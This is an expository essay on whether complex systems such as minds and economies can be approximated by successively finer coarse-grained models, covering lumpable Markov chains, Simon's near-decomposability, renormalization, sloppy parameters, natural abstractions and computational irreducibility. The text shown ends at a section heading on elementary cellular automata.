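# Can complex systems such as minds and societies always be approximated at successive levels of abstraction?

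## What it means to approximate a system at a level of abstraction

To approximate a complex system at a level of abstraction is to describe it with far fewer quantities than it contains, and to explain or predict its behaviour from those quantities alone. Economists do this when they summarise the working lives of millions of people with an unemployment rate, an inflation rate and a growth rate. Neuroscientists do it when they replace tens of billions of neurons with the average activity of a few hundred brain regions. It is an open question whether every brain or economy has a series of such descriptions, starting with a rough one, in which each is more detailed and accurate than the last and all require much less computation than a simulation of the whole system.

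Some people tend to assume the answer is yes, because approximation has worked for gases, planets and the weather. Others hold that in minds and societies, the discarded details repeatedly turn out to matter. Much of the disagreement comes from imprecise terms, so this section starts by defining them.

### States, summaries and closed levels

A micro-state is a full description of a system at one moment, in the finest detail the modeller uses. It might give the value of every neuron, or the job, savings and plans of every person in a country. An economist's micro-state would be a very crude summary by a chemist's standards. A coarse-graining is a rule that maps many micro-states to one summary state and discards the other detail. A macro-variable is a quantity defined on the summary state, such as temperature or the unemployment rate. A level of abstraction is a set of macro-variables together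 with the rules said to govern them.

Finding the rules is harder than defining macro-variables. Anyone can define a macro-variable, such as the number of citizens whose surnames have an even number of letters. The philosophers Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, consider purely descriptive levels trivial for this reason. Dropping decimal places from a measurement creates a new level of description, but we learn nothing from it.

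People usually want a closed level, one whose present state is enough to predict its next state, exactly or within a stated error, without information from lower levels. Computer programs are the standard example. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) points out that when a script runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, not on what any electron in the machine is doing. The paper's formal version compares how much information the past of the macro-variables gives about their own future with how much the past of the micro-states gives about that same future. If the two amounts are equal, the micro-states add no information about that future and the level is closed.

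There is a second way to put the condition, and it is easier to test. Start from some micro-state s. One route is to let the system run for a step and then summarise the result. The other is to summarise s first and then apply the macro-level rule to the summary. The level is closed if both routes arrive at the same summary, whichever s one started from. In symbols, with T for the system's own rule, f for the coarse-graining and F for the macro-level rule:

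f(T(s)) = F(f(s)) for every micro-state s.

In *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, Butterfield (2014) uses "meshing" for what mathematicians call the commuting of coarse-graining and time-evolution. He explains that without meshing, some micro-states that share a summary evolve into states with different summaries, so the macro-level looks random even if the underlying system is strictly deterministic.

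Real cases seldom satisfy the equation exactly. The approximate form requires only that the two routes end within some distance ε of each other, where ε is the error term. Butterfield, quoted in *Inter-Theory Relations in Physics* (2018), also allows that the meshing "may not last for all times". For example, a rule for the economy may hold for twenty years and then fail.

### Merging two states into one

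A Markov chain is a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. A three-state chain could model workers who, each month, are in one of two kinds of job (A1 or A2) or unemployed (B). For simplicity, nobody in this example returns from B, and half the workers start in each kind of job. A statistician who records only whether people have work merges A1 and A2 into a single state, A. The merged model then needs one number, the monthly probability of moving from A to B.

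Suppose first that workers in both jobs lose them with probability 0.10. The merged model with 0.10 is then exact, regardless of who holds which job or how people move between jobs. This is a simple case of lumpability, a condition that the mathematicians John Kemeny and J. Laurie Snell published in 1960. It requires any two micro-states in the same group to have the same total probability of moving into each of the other groups. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) states their theorem that the merged process is a Markov chain from every starting distribution if and only if the grouping meets this condition in its strong form.

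Now suppose the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.14. No single number is right for both jobs. The statistician picks 0.12, so the forecast for the coming month is off by 0.02 for any worker whose kind of job is known. *Edge-based mean-field approximation of dynamics on networks via approximate lumping* (2026) expresses the general condition for exact merging as a matrix equation, QC = Cq. Here Q holds the transition rates of the full system, C records which micro-state belongs to which group, and q holds the rates of the merged system. If no q satisfies the equation, QC − Cq is the error term, and the sensible choice is the q that makes it smallest. In this example, least squares gives 0.12. The resulting error is small. If nobody changes jobs, 28.5% of the workers still have work after ten months, and the merged model gives 27.9%.

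The result is different if the probabilities are 0.02 for A1 and 0.50 for A2. The average is 0.26, and the merged model forecasts total job losses perfectly for the first month. But within a few months nearly everyone in A2 has lost their job, so almost all the people still working are in A1. The true rate of job loss in A drops from 0.26 in the first month to under 0.04 in the sixth. After ten months, 41% of the workers still have jobs, but the merged model predicts 5%. A different rate could be chosen to fit the tenth month, but it would be badly wrong for the first. The rate depends on how long people have already been in A, which the label "A" doesn't record. Splitting A back into A1 and A2 makes the forecast exact again.

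The error came from the lack of mixing between jobs. If the monthly chances of losing a job remain 0.02 and 0.50, but everyone who stays employed is reassigned to one of the two jobs at even odds each month, the group loses exactly 26% every month. The merged model forecasts this without error, even though the Kemeny–Snell condition fails and the forecast for a worker in a known job is still off by 0.24. This is called weak lumpability, which means that merging works from some starting distributions but not from all.

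| Chance of leaving A1 and A2 | Movement between A1 and A2 | Rate in merged model | Still in A after ten steps | Merged forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.10 | any | 0.10 | 34.9% | 34.9% |
| 0.10 and 0.14 | none | 0.12 | 28.5% | 27.9% |
| 0.02 and 0.50 | none | 0.26 | 40.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.02 and 0.50 | even reshuffle each step | 0.26 | 4.9% | 4.9% |

In a chain this small, the repair just restores the original system, so it saves nothing. In larger chains, it can leave a much smaller model. If A1 and A2 each stand for a million micro-states, and those within each group have the same probabilities of moving to the other groups, a model with three states can replace one with about two million.

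### The trivial answer and the real question

Splitting always works if one keeps going, because any finite system with computable rules has at least one perfectly accurate model, a full simulation of itself. Such a system can therefore always be approximated, but only in a trivial sense. (Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith would reject even this claim for minds and societies, because they deny that anyone can write down the rules.) *A quantitative definition of organismality and its application to lichen* (2016) makes the same point about compressing a model's states. If only accuracy counted, the best compression would map every state to itself.

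A perfect replica of a system would explain little about it. *Approximating Reality* (American Scientist, 2023) gives the example of ocean waves, which could in principle be studied by simulating every molecule of water. The simulation would be as hard to understand as the ocean itself, so researchers would still need a simplified model to work out what causes the different kinds of wave.

At the other extreme, a single summary state that contains every micro-state trivially predicts its own future, because it never changes. Rosas and colleagues show that the closed levels of a system form a hierarchy, with the full model at the bottom and a one-state model at the top. Since every system has these two closed levels, closure alone is too weak a requirement. Butterfield notes a similar case in physics: a conserved quantity such as total energy always meshes with the micro-level dynamics, because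 it stays constant.

A graded sequence of approximations is a series of levels from rough to fine, in which each step adds accuracy but still takes less computation than simulating the whole system. *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems* (2014) treats the choice of description as an optimisation problem. The modeller first chooses which observables to predict, then looks for the description that best trades off accuracy on those observables against the computation needed to predict them. The best description may change if the modeller chooses different observables.

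*Optimal Causal Inference* (Still, Crutchfield and Ellison, 2007) traces such a trade-off for several small random processes. It measures, in bits, how much information each model stores about the past and how much that information reveals about the future. A single parameter sets how heavily storage counts against prediction. As that weight falls, the best model grows from one state, which predicts nothing, to the smallest set of states that predicts as well as the whole past would. The paper calls the result a graded hierarchy of approximations. In principle, the method yields one for any process with known statistics.

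The shape of the curve relating a model's size to its predictive power depends on the process. One process emits random 0s and 1s but never two 0s in a row. Storing 41% of the information in the last three symbols predicts it as well as storing all of it. Another process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. Any compression loses some predictive information, but a model with 70% of the full complexity still captures 90% of it. The worst tradeoff comes from the sequence 0011 repeated forever. It holds two bits of predictive information, and capturing each takes exactly one bit of storage, so halving the model halves the predictive information it captures. This sequence is as simple and regular as a clock, and it compresses badly only because it has no irrelevant detail to discard.

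So we can't tell whether a system has a graded sequence just from whether it is simple or complex. It also matters which resource we measure. Still and colleagues measure storage, but a process might need very little storage and still take as many steps to compute as it takes to happen. Sceptics claim this about certain cellular automata (grids of cells that update by simple local rules).

### The comparison with pi

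Some people who argue over whether humans have one true set of values compare describing those values to approximating pi with a fraction. No fraction is the one true approximation of pi. 3 is easy to remember, 22/7 is more accurate, and 355/113 is more accurate still but harder to remember, so the right choice depends on the job. On this view, a person's values, like the person's brain, can be described in many ways, none of which is the correct one.

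This example illustrates a graded sequence very well, because the error falls from 0.14 to 0.0013 to 0.0000003 with only a few more digits. But pi is unusually easy to approximate. A standard procedure produces each successive good fraction with a guarantee about its error, and no comparable procedure exists for systems in general. Pi is also constant, so the error of 22/7 never changes, whereas the merged model with 0.02 and 0.50 was faultless for a month and useless within a year.

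The third difficulty is that levels, unlike fractions, do not line up in a single order from worse to better. Christian List, in his chapter for Robertson and Wilson, defines one level as higher than another if it draws strictly coarser distinctions among the same possibilities, and on that definition many pairs of levels have no order. Biology and geology, for example, may both be higher than physics without either being higher than the other. A neural description of a person may answer some questions better than a psychological one and others worse, and there need not be a single quantity, like distance from pi, that settles which description is closer to the truth.

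### Four claims that people run together

"Minds can be approximated" may mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for the rest.

The weakest claim is that good levels exist, meaning that some of the system's possible coarse-grainings are closed or nearly closed, take little computation to use, and are not trivial. This is a claim about the system, so it could be true even if nobody ever found out.

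A stronger claim is that scientists could derive those levels from lower ones. List distinguishes supervenience from reduction. Psychological facts supervene on physical facts if no two situations could differ psychologically without also differing physically. Reduction also requires that every psychological sentence can be translated into an equivalent physical one. Many philosophers accept supervenience but doubt that such a translation exists. Butterfield adds that a definition a million pages long would logically count as a reduction, but it would be useless to science, so for scientific purposes it may as well be a failure. But people often use levels without deriving them. According to American Scientist, epidemiologists modelled COVID-19 while they knew little about the virus by using one parameter, the reproduction number, to stand in for the biology they didn't know.

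Good levels of abstraction can be hard to find because the number of ways to group a system's states grows super-exponentially with the number of states. Three states can be grouped in 5 ways, ten in 115,975, and twenty in about 52 trillion. Rosas and colleagues note this growth and also warn that a full description of a system's parts may not help people see its higher levels. In deep learning, for example, engineers can read every number in a network and still not understand it. But people don't search blindly. Some algorithms look for good groupings, and physicists used temperature long before they agreed that atoms existed.

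Finally, someone may claim that a level is accurate enough for a given purpose. According to American Scientist, an astrophysicist studying how a star changes over billions of years can reasonably treat it as a sphere, but one studying how sound travels through the same star may not be able to. Whether the sphere is a good approximation therefore depends on what it is used for.

An argument can settle one of these claims and leave another open. If a philosopher proved that nobody will ever derive psychology from neurons, that would defeat the derivation claim, but it would still be quite possible that psychology is a nearly closed level. Similarly, an economist who showed that a model with ten variables forecasts next quarter's growth tolerably well would have supported its adequacy for that one purpose, but would have given little evidence about whether a model with a thousand variables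 would do better.

### What is predicted, and how reliably

Token prediction means predicting what one particular system will do, such as whether this country will enter a recession next spring or what this woman will decide on Tuesday. Type prediction means reproducing how systems of that kind behave, such as how often market economies have recessions and how long these last, or how quickly people forget a list of words. A model can be excellent at type prediction and useless at token prediction. A die is the extreme case, because we know the long-run frequencies but can't predict the next throw. Critics who cite the recessions a model missed can therefore be right about its token prediction, while defenders who cite its realistic business cycles are right about its type prediction.

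The other distinction is between worst-case guarantees, which cover every starting point or every system in a class, and typical-case guarantees, which cover most of them or the average one. Kemeny and Snell's condition is worst-case because it requires merging to work from every starting distribution. The example of the reshuffled workers fails this condition, but nothing is lost as a result.

Michel and Siegle (2024), in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, prove two kinds of bound on the error of a merged model. They measure the error by spreading the model's forecast for each macro-state over its micro-states in fixed proportions, then adding up the absolute differences from the true probabilities. The first bound comes from assuming that every step adds as much error as the worst macro-state generates, so it grows in proportion to time. The second weights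 each macro-state's error by the merged model's probability of being in that state.

For the chain with 0.02 and 0.50, no mixing, and an even spread over the two jobs, the worst-case bound grows by 0.24 a step and passes 2 at the ninth. Errors of this kind cannot exceed 2, so the bound is uninformative from then on. The weighted bound never rises above 0.93, because people leave A and the model makes no new error about B. The merged model is bad whichever bound is used, but the gap between the bounds shows how far a worst-case figure can overstate the error.

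The same caution applies to proofs that some class of systems resists prediction. Such a proof usually shows that no method works for every member of the class, though a method might still work for nearly all of them, including the particular brain or economy that someone wants to predict. But a method that usually works can fail when accuracy matters most. A model of banking that is right in almost every month may be wrong in the month of a bank run, and a regulator would give up a good deal of average accuracy for warning of the run.

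## The case that useful levels can almost always be found

Michel and Siegle note that Markov chains can't in general be expected to have a grouping of states that merges exactly. Optimists about approximation accept this, but they think the systems people meet in practice are unlike chains with randomly chosen probabilities. They point to weak links between groups of parts, averaging at large scales, insensitivity to most parameters, and the loss of information through chaos. These work in different ways, so an objection to one may not apply to the others.

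### Strong links inside blocks, weak links between them

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon gave the best-known argument. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first, the temperature varies widely from one cubicle to the next. After several hours, the temperature is nearly uniform within each room but still differs between rooms. After several days, it is almost uniform throughout the building. Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable because its parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them.

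A small version has two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. The four cubicles stand in a row, so only A2 and B1 touch the wall between the rooms. Each row of this matrix gives the weights that determine a cubicle's next temperature:

| Next temperature of | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

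The large numbers form two square blocks along the diagonal, and only the two entries of 0.02 connect the blocks. If the cubicles start at 30, 10, 20 and 0 degrees, their temperatures change as follows:

| Step | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 24.0 | 16.2 | 13.8 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 20.1 | 19.6 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| 40 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 12.6 | 12.5 |
| 200 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 14.9 | 14.9 |

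Differences inside a room almost vanish within five steps, while the difference between the rooms takes about 35 steps to halve, so one thermometer per room is enough from step five onwards. The aggregate model has two variables, the rooms' average temperatures, and at each step it moves each average 1% of the way towards the other. If it starts from the true averages at step five, it forecasts 17.38 degrees for room A at step 40, and the true figure is 17.44. It does worse if it starts at step zero, because A2 is then colder than B1 and heat flows into the warmer room.

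The merged model of workers in the previous section failed because nobody moved between the two kinds of job. Here, heat mixes inside each room much faster than it leaves, so the room's average temperature is soon nearly all that matters for the other room.

Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, treat the general case by representing a nearly decomposable system as a set of independent subsystems plus an aggregate system with one variable for each subsystem. Shpak, Stadler and colleagues, in *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, write the full matrix as A = A* + εC, where A* contains only the blocks and ε is the strength of the coupling between them. If ε is small enough, the error stays within whatever limit the modeller sets. Hartfiel (1996), in *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem*, reports that when such a matrix holds probabilities and is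 raised to successive powers, the rows within each diagonal block become nearly identical after fairly few steps, so the starting position inside a block hardly affects the forecast.

*Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) relates the accuracy of the approximation to the strongest coupling between blocks and to properties of the blocks themselves. In the aggregate model of the four-cubicle building, the gap between the rooms closes by 2% a step, while the true figure is 1.93%. Halving the flow between the rooms cuts this error to a quarter of its size.

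The theorem applies only if the coupling is weak. Simon concedes that coupling is weak in "vanishingly few systems out of all those that are thinkable", but says that such systems are far from rare in nature. For example, covalent bonds inside molecules are roughly ten times as strong as the hydrogen bonds between them. Employees deal mostly with people in their own department, and the price of a commodity depends mainly on a few other prices and some overall measures of the economy.

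Simon also explains why such systems would be common in nature. In his parable, two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, build watches with about 1,000 parts, and telephone calls keep interrupting them. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and it falls to pieces if he puts it down unfinished. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten units into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch. When interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on. If the chance of interruption is 1% for each part added, Tempus completes about 44 of every million watches he starts, while Hora completes nine in ten of his units. Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. An exact calculation gives about 2,000, but the argument holds with either figure. Simon infers that most complex things around us have stable intermediate parts, because complex things without them haven't had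 time to evolve.

This explains why complex things have parts within parts, but it doesn't show that the parts interact weakly once assembled. In a finished watch, for example, stopping one gear stops the rest. The philosopher William Wimsatt has argued that natural selection tends to make the parts of organisms more dependent on one another over time. Shpak and colleagues tested whether evolving populations satisfy the Simon–Ando condition by settling quickly around local peaks of fitness and moving slowly between them. They found that a wide range of model populations do when only point mutations occur and the mutation rate is low enough. With genetic recombination, which mixes genes from two parents, the condition appears hard to satisfy.

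Simon himself mentions some awkward cases. Nerve cells allow strong, specific interactions over long distances, so a brain region may not be as separate from other regions as one room is from another. He makes an exception for household consumption because it has strong links to most of the economy. He expects societies to be nearly decomposable partly because a person can carry on only one conversation at a time, but he excludes mass communication from this argument, and that is a bigger exception now than it was in 1962.

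Simon also says that complex systems without this structure "may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding". If he is right, the success of science is biased evidence for his view, because the systems scientists understand well would be nearly decomposable even if most systems were not. Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's essay, recalls that the idea of hierarchy was challenged when people began applying complexity theory to social systems and organisations.

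A system that doesn't divide into neat blocks may still have a good aggregate model. Michel and Siegle define groupings that are almost exactly lumpable, with a tolerance the modeller can set beforehand to guarantee a limit on the error added per step. *Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain* (Sonnentag, 2025) does not require the reduced model to be a Markov chain. Its method finds usable reductions for some chains when grouping states finds none. But its test for how many variables to keep is very slow, so a small model may exist and still take a long time to find.

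### Block averaging in physics

Physicists can describe a whole magnet with a few variables, even though it isn't divided into distinct parts and its atoms interact with their neighbours in much the same way throughout. Renormalization is their method for finding out which details still matter at larger and larger scales.

The standard example is the Ising model, a grid on which each site has a "spin" of +1 or −1. Neighbouring spins tend to align, and heat disrupts this alignment. To average over blocks, a physicist divides the grid into squares of, say, three by three sites and replaces each square with a single spin that takes the majority value. She then shrinks the picture so that each square becomes one site of a new grid, works out which interaction strengths would produce the new grid's statistics, and repeats the procedure.

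The calculation is easiest for a single line of spins with no external magnetic field. Let t be the correlation between neighbours, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always match. Instead of taking a majority, the physicist keeps every second spin and discards the rest. The remaining neighbours used to be two sites apart, so their correlation is t². If t starts at 0.9, repeating this gives 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and 0.03. The procedure leaves the values 0 and 1 unchanged, so they are called fixed points. Any value in between shrinks towards 0, so at large scales the spins look independent.

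A two-dimensional grid approaches another fixed point at its critical temperature, the temperature at which the magnet loses its magnetisation. Patches of aligned spins then come in all sizes, and the grid looks statistically the same after each round of averaging. Small departures from this fixed point grow or shrink by a constant factor per round, and most shrink. If the factor is one half, ten rounds reduce a departure to less than a thousandth of its original size, and a visible piece of metal allows many more than ten rounds.

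This is why most microscopic detail stops mattering. In the Ising model, the only departures from the critical point that grow with averaging are the distance from the critical temperature and the strength of an outside magnetic field. Two magnets may differ in how strongly each spin interacts with its second and third neighbours, but these differences disappear after enough averaging. Physicists call this universality. As Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) explain in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, the same statistics describe magnetic fluctuations in ferromagnets, density fluctuations where liquid and gas become indistinguishable, and composition fluctuations where two liquids begin to mix.

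Some details still matter after renormalization, even in physics. The critical temperature, for example, depends on the material. Machta and colleagues add that the simplest Ising model poorly describes even a ferromagnet if someone observes individual spins.

The argument is hard to extend to minds and societies because renormalization relies on a gap between the scale of the parts and the scale of the observations. Machta and colleagues acknowledge that many other sciences lack a clear gap. People also differ from iron atoms, which are interchangeable and affect distant atoms mainly through their neighbours. A head of government can affect every household in a country with one decision, and averaging over neighbourhoods would not make that person's character less important. Even in physics, theorists have constructed systems whose renormalization flows no algorithm can predict.

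### Parameters that barely matter

Machta and colleagues look for something similar in models that nobody knows how to average systematically, such as models of the chemical reactions inside a cell. These models often have dozens of parameters, many known only roughly, but they can still predict well.

Suppose a model has parameters θ1, θ2 and so on, and gives each possible observation x a probability P(x). The Fisher information matrix measures how easily data could distinguish the model from one with slightly different parameters. Its entries are

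g(i, j) = −(the average over x of ∂² log P(x) / ∂θi ∂θj).

Each eigenvector of this matrix is a combination of parameters, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the predictions respond to changes in that combination. Combinations with large eigenvalues are called "stiff" because a small change in them noticeably alters the predictions, while those with tiny eigenvalues are called "sloppy" because they can change a lot with little effect.

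For example, an observer might measure only the total amount remaining from one unit each of two radioactive substances, both with a decay rate of 1. Raising both rates to 1.1 lowers the total at time 1 from 0.736 to 0.666. Raising one to 1.1 and lowering the other to 0.9 raises it only to 0.739. The sum of the rates is therefore stiff and their difference is sloppy, so predicting the total requires a good estimate of the sum but only a rough one of the difference.

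Machta and colleagues show how such a hierarchy develops in a model of particles hopping along a line. Seven parameters give the chances that a particle stays where it is or jumps to one of the six nearest sites. After a single step, an observer can infer each chance from where the particles landed, and all seven matter equally. After several steps, the eigenvalues differ by many orders of magnitude. The stiffest combination is the rate at which particles appear or disappear, followed by their average drift and then how fast they spread out. The rest affect only finer features of the particles' distribution, such as its skewness.

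Those top three combinations are also the three terms of the diffusion equation, which physicists use to describe many kinds of random motion in small particles. Physicists can't infer the bond angle of a water molecule from a measurement of diffusion, and they don't need to know it to predict diffusion.

The group ran a similar test on a 64 × 64 Ising model with 13 parameters, observing fewer of the spins each round. The eigenvalues for temperature and external field hardly shrank, while the others fell with each round. So the stiff parameter combinations were the same two that grow under renormalization.

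The same pattern appears in models without an obvious way to average. Machta and colleagues plot eigenvalues for models of radioactive decay, a neural network and a cell signalling pathway, and in each case they fall off roughly geometrically. If the eigenvalues span a factor of ten billion, estimating the sloppiest combination takes ten billion times as much data as estimating the stiffest. Abbott, Transtrum and colleagues (2021) review similar results from physics, biology, economics and engineering. They picture a model's possible predictions as a shape with one dimension per parameter. It is typically a "hyperribbon", much longer in some directions than in others, and a model with only the long directions covers most of it.

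This is good evidence that modellers of complicated systems can often do without most of their parameters. But they still have to track the system's state. *Invariance before structure* (2026) distinguishes parameter-space compression, where only a few combinations of parameters affect large-scale behaviour, from state-space compression, where a coarse-grained description of the states predicts the future. A weather model might have five parameters that matter and still need millions of numbers to describe today's winds and temperatures. Parameter-space compression is therefore more promising for type prediction than for token prediction. It may let someone reproduce how economies typically behave without letting them predict what a particular economy will do next year.

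Whether a parameter is sloppy also depends on what people observe. Machta and colleagues say that we can't expect a hierarchy if experimenters measure one parameter at a time. A reaction rate might be sloppy in all the data from healthy cells and become critical once a drug blocks an alternative pathway. The same could happen in an economic model when a government introduces a new policy. So a simplified model that fits past data very well may fail to predict the effects of the interventions people most want to use it for.

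### Chaos and natural abstractions

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that useful levels should be common because most information about a system doesn't travel far. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that a short summary usually contains nearly everything about a system that matters at a distance (for example, far away in space or far in the future), and that many different kinds of minds would learn the same summaries.

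Wentworth illustrates the mechanism with frictionless billiard balls. If a player's aim is slightly off, the first ball hits the second slightly off-centre, which sends the second off at a larger angle. When the balls are 20 radii apart, the error grows about tenfold with each collision, so an error of a billionth of a radian makes the forecast useless after about nine collisions. But collisions don't change the total energy, so the player's estimate of it stays as accurate as it was at the start. Similarly, someone who waits long enough can still predict the temperature and pressure of a gas in a box from its energy, volume and number of molecules. Wentworth expects most dynamical systems to be like this: a few quantities persist, and chaos makes a great deal of other detail useless for prediction.

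Wentworth accepts that the length of the summary is an empirical question. A gas has about 10²³ molecules, and a summary that left out only ten million of their positions would be too long to be useful. The quantities that survive may also not be the ones we need. A forecaster can't predict whether it will rain next week from the total energy of the atmosphere.

The argument also fits gases better than living things, which store information and protect it from chaos. Cells copy genes almost exactly for thousands of generations, and people lock their doors and keep records. This doesn't refute Wentworth, because a gene is a good abstraction. But if a society preserves millions of separate facts, any of which might affect its future, the summary has to be long.

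Other critics object that the hypothesis doesn't account for all human concepts. We can call a document surreal or funny, but neither word seems to correspond to a physical quantity that survives chaos. We can also ask whether a chronicle of an ancient battle is accurate even if every other trace of the battle has vanished, so that nothing observable depends on the answer. Wentworth agrees that physical chaos can't produce all of these concepts. He thinks the broader idea of information relevant at a distance can account for them, once it includes people's models of the world and of each other's models. That would need a theory of minds, and the billiard-ball example gives little reason to expect such a theory to be simple.

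Wentworth and David Lorell make the idea more precise in *Natural Latents* (2025). They divide a system into parts and look for a summary that meets two conditions. Once you know the summary, learning about one part doesn't help you predict the others, and you can work out the summary from any one of the parts. For example, if you flip a bent coin 2,000 times and treat the first thousand flips and the second thousand as the parts, the coin's bias nearly meets both conditions. The two halves are independent once you know the bias, and you can estimate the bias quite precisely from either half. The paper shows that if two observers make the same predictions about the parts and each has such a summary, you can work out either summary from the other. Small violations of the conditions cause only small errors in this result.

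This supports the claim that different minds would agree on natural abstractions where these exist, but it doesn't show that they usually exist. For example, two fair coins that land the same way three times in four share some information, but no summary meets both conditions exactly. There is also some evidence from machine learning, where networks with different architectures and random starting points often learn similar representations. *Invariance before structure* attributes this to parameter-space compression. But many of these networks learn from similar data, so their agreement may partly reflect that data rather than what any mind would learn.

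### How a level can be real when its instances differ

In *Special Sciences* (1974), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argues that higher levels are more than shorthand for the physics underneath, because sciences such as economics have real laws about kinds of things that physics doesn't recognise. His example is Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. People can pay with coins, shells, paper notes or a signature on a cheque, and these have almost nothing physical in common. A physicist could describe each payment, but a list of all the physical forms payment can take would be endless and would not correspond to any law of physics.

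Many philosophers now hold some version of this view. According to Robertson and Wilson, it has gradually become orthodoxy that the best explanation need not be at the fundamental level. Two explanations at different levels can also both be correct. For example, lightning may explain why a particular bushfire started, while climate change explains it at another level.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim asked why the instances of a kind should obey the same law if they are physically so different. Jade, for example, is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and we learn little about one by testing samples of the other. Universality is a partial answer, because it explains how a fluid and a magnet with different microscopic interactions can obey the same large-scale law. For money, the explanation would have to be that people accept coins and cheques for the same reasons. Fodor's argument therefore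 depends on stable regularities in how people behave, but can't establish that they exist.

Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) proposes that a pattern in data is real if a description that uses it is shorter than a list of every data point, even if the description has to include corrections. Dennett's example is a bar-code pattern of black and white dots with random noise. Listing 900 such dots one by one takes 900 bits. If noise has flipped 10% of them, someone who knows the bars needs only about 422 bits to record the errors, plus a few to describe the bars. If noise has flipped a quarter of the dots, recording the errors takes about 730 bits. If it has flipped half, recording the errors takes all 900 bits, so the description saves nothing and there is no pattern by Dennett's test.

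Dennett applies this to beliefs and desires, which he counts as real patterns if they let us predict people far better than chance from far less information than a full description of their brains. This holds even if two people with the same belief have very different neurons. He also accepts that two observers might find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own errors, and that there may be no further fact about who is right.

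This gives the comparison with pi in the previous section a better basis. But Dennett's standard is easy to meet. A pattern that saves 1% of the bits is real by this test but may have no practical use. A real pattern also may not have its own rules of change. Someone could compress a snapshot of a crowd very well without being able to predict where anyone will go.

### When one level nests inside another

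Rosas and colleagues supply a stricter test based on how a level changes over time. They first group together histories that lead to the same forecast for everything that comes later. Each group is called a causal state. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them form an ε-machine, the simplest machine that predicts the process as well as its full past would.

We can test whether any macro-level depends on something below it by comparing two machines that predict the level's future. The first uses only the level's own past, while the second, called the υ-machine, uses the full micro-level past. If the υ-machine predicts better, the macro-level depends on something below it.

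The merged model of workers from the previous section illustrates this. When both jobs have a 10% monthly chance of loss, each machine needs only two states, employed and unemployed. When the chances are 2% and 50% and nobody changes jobs, the υ-machine needs three states, one for each job and one for unemployment. The machine that uses only employment status needs a separate state for each possible length of employment, with no upper limit, because someone who has been employed longer is more likely to have the safer job. Discarding detail in this case makes the best available model more complicated, and that model still predicts worse than the υ-machine.

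Rosas and colleagues distinguish three kinds of closure. A level is informationally closed, as defined in the previous section, if the micro-states add nothing to the forecast. It is causally closed if setting its macro-variables guarantees particular outcomes at the same level. It is computationally closed if its machine can be obtained by merging states of the machine below. Computationally closed levels are the ones that nest, with each coarser machine a simplified version of the finer ones beneath it. Rosas and colleagues find such levels in models of diffusion, magnets, random walks on networks, interacting agents, and memory storage and recall.

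They also suggest why living things might have causally closed levels. It is almost impossible to change the momentum of one chosen molecule in a glass of water, but easy to warm the whole glass. Organisms survive by acting on themselves and their surroundings, and they can do so with little effort only if coarse actions have reliable effects. So evolution may favour bodies and brains with such levels. This partly fills the gap in Simon's argument by giving a reason for the levels to stay closed after the parts have come together. It might apply to institutions too, since managers and governments also need ways to act that work without knowledge of every employee or citizen.

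Later work applies related ideas to machine learning. *Invariance before structure* connects state-space compression with the information bottleneck, a method that keeps only the information in an input that helps with a task. Researchers have linked this method to better performance on new examples and greater robustness to noise in the input.

The main difficulty with brains and economies is observing the whole system. Rosas and colleagues warn that causal states show what would happen under an intervention only if the system is fully observed, or if the measured probabilities stay the same when someone intervenes. Otherwise they only give the best forecast from the available data. A neuroscientist who records a few thousand neurons could find a level that looks closed, intervene on it, and discover that the result depends on neurons she never measured.

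## The case that some systems allow no shortcut, tested on cellular automata

Even someone who observes every part of a system and knows its rules exactly may have no quick way to predict what it will do. The physicist Stephen Wolfram made the best-known case for this in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). He calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with much less work than the process itself takes. To learn its state after a million steps, one has to run a million steps or do about as much computation in some other way. Wolfram thinks that such processes are common in nature and that this is why theorists have struggled with complex systems.

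Wolfram thinks traditional methods may still predict some aspects of an irreducible system, and because nobody can tell in advance how many, he thinks it is always worth trying. But he says an accurate model of such a system must involve "computations that are as sophisticated as those in the system itself". He and the optimists of the previous section therefore agree that some aspects of these systems are predictable, but they disagree about how much of what people care about can be predicted.

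Complicated behaviour doesn't prove that a system is irreducible. One of Wolfram's examples generates successive powers of 2 as rows of decimal digits. Each new digit is the last digit of twice the old one, plus 1 if the old digit's right-hand neighbour is 5 or more. The rows soon look patternless, but squaring a power of 2 doubles its exponent, so getting from 2 to 2¹⁰⁰ takes only six squarings and two extra doublings (2, 2³, 2⁶, 2¹², 2²⁵, 2⁵⁰, 2¹⁰⁰) instead of 99 doublings. Wolfram estimates that this method takes about n(log n)³ operations to reach row n, compared with n² for running every step.

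### Elementary cellular automata

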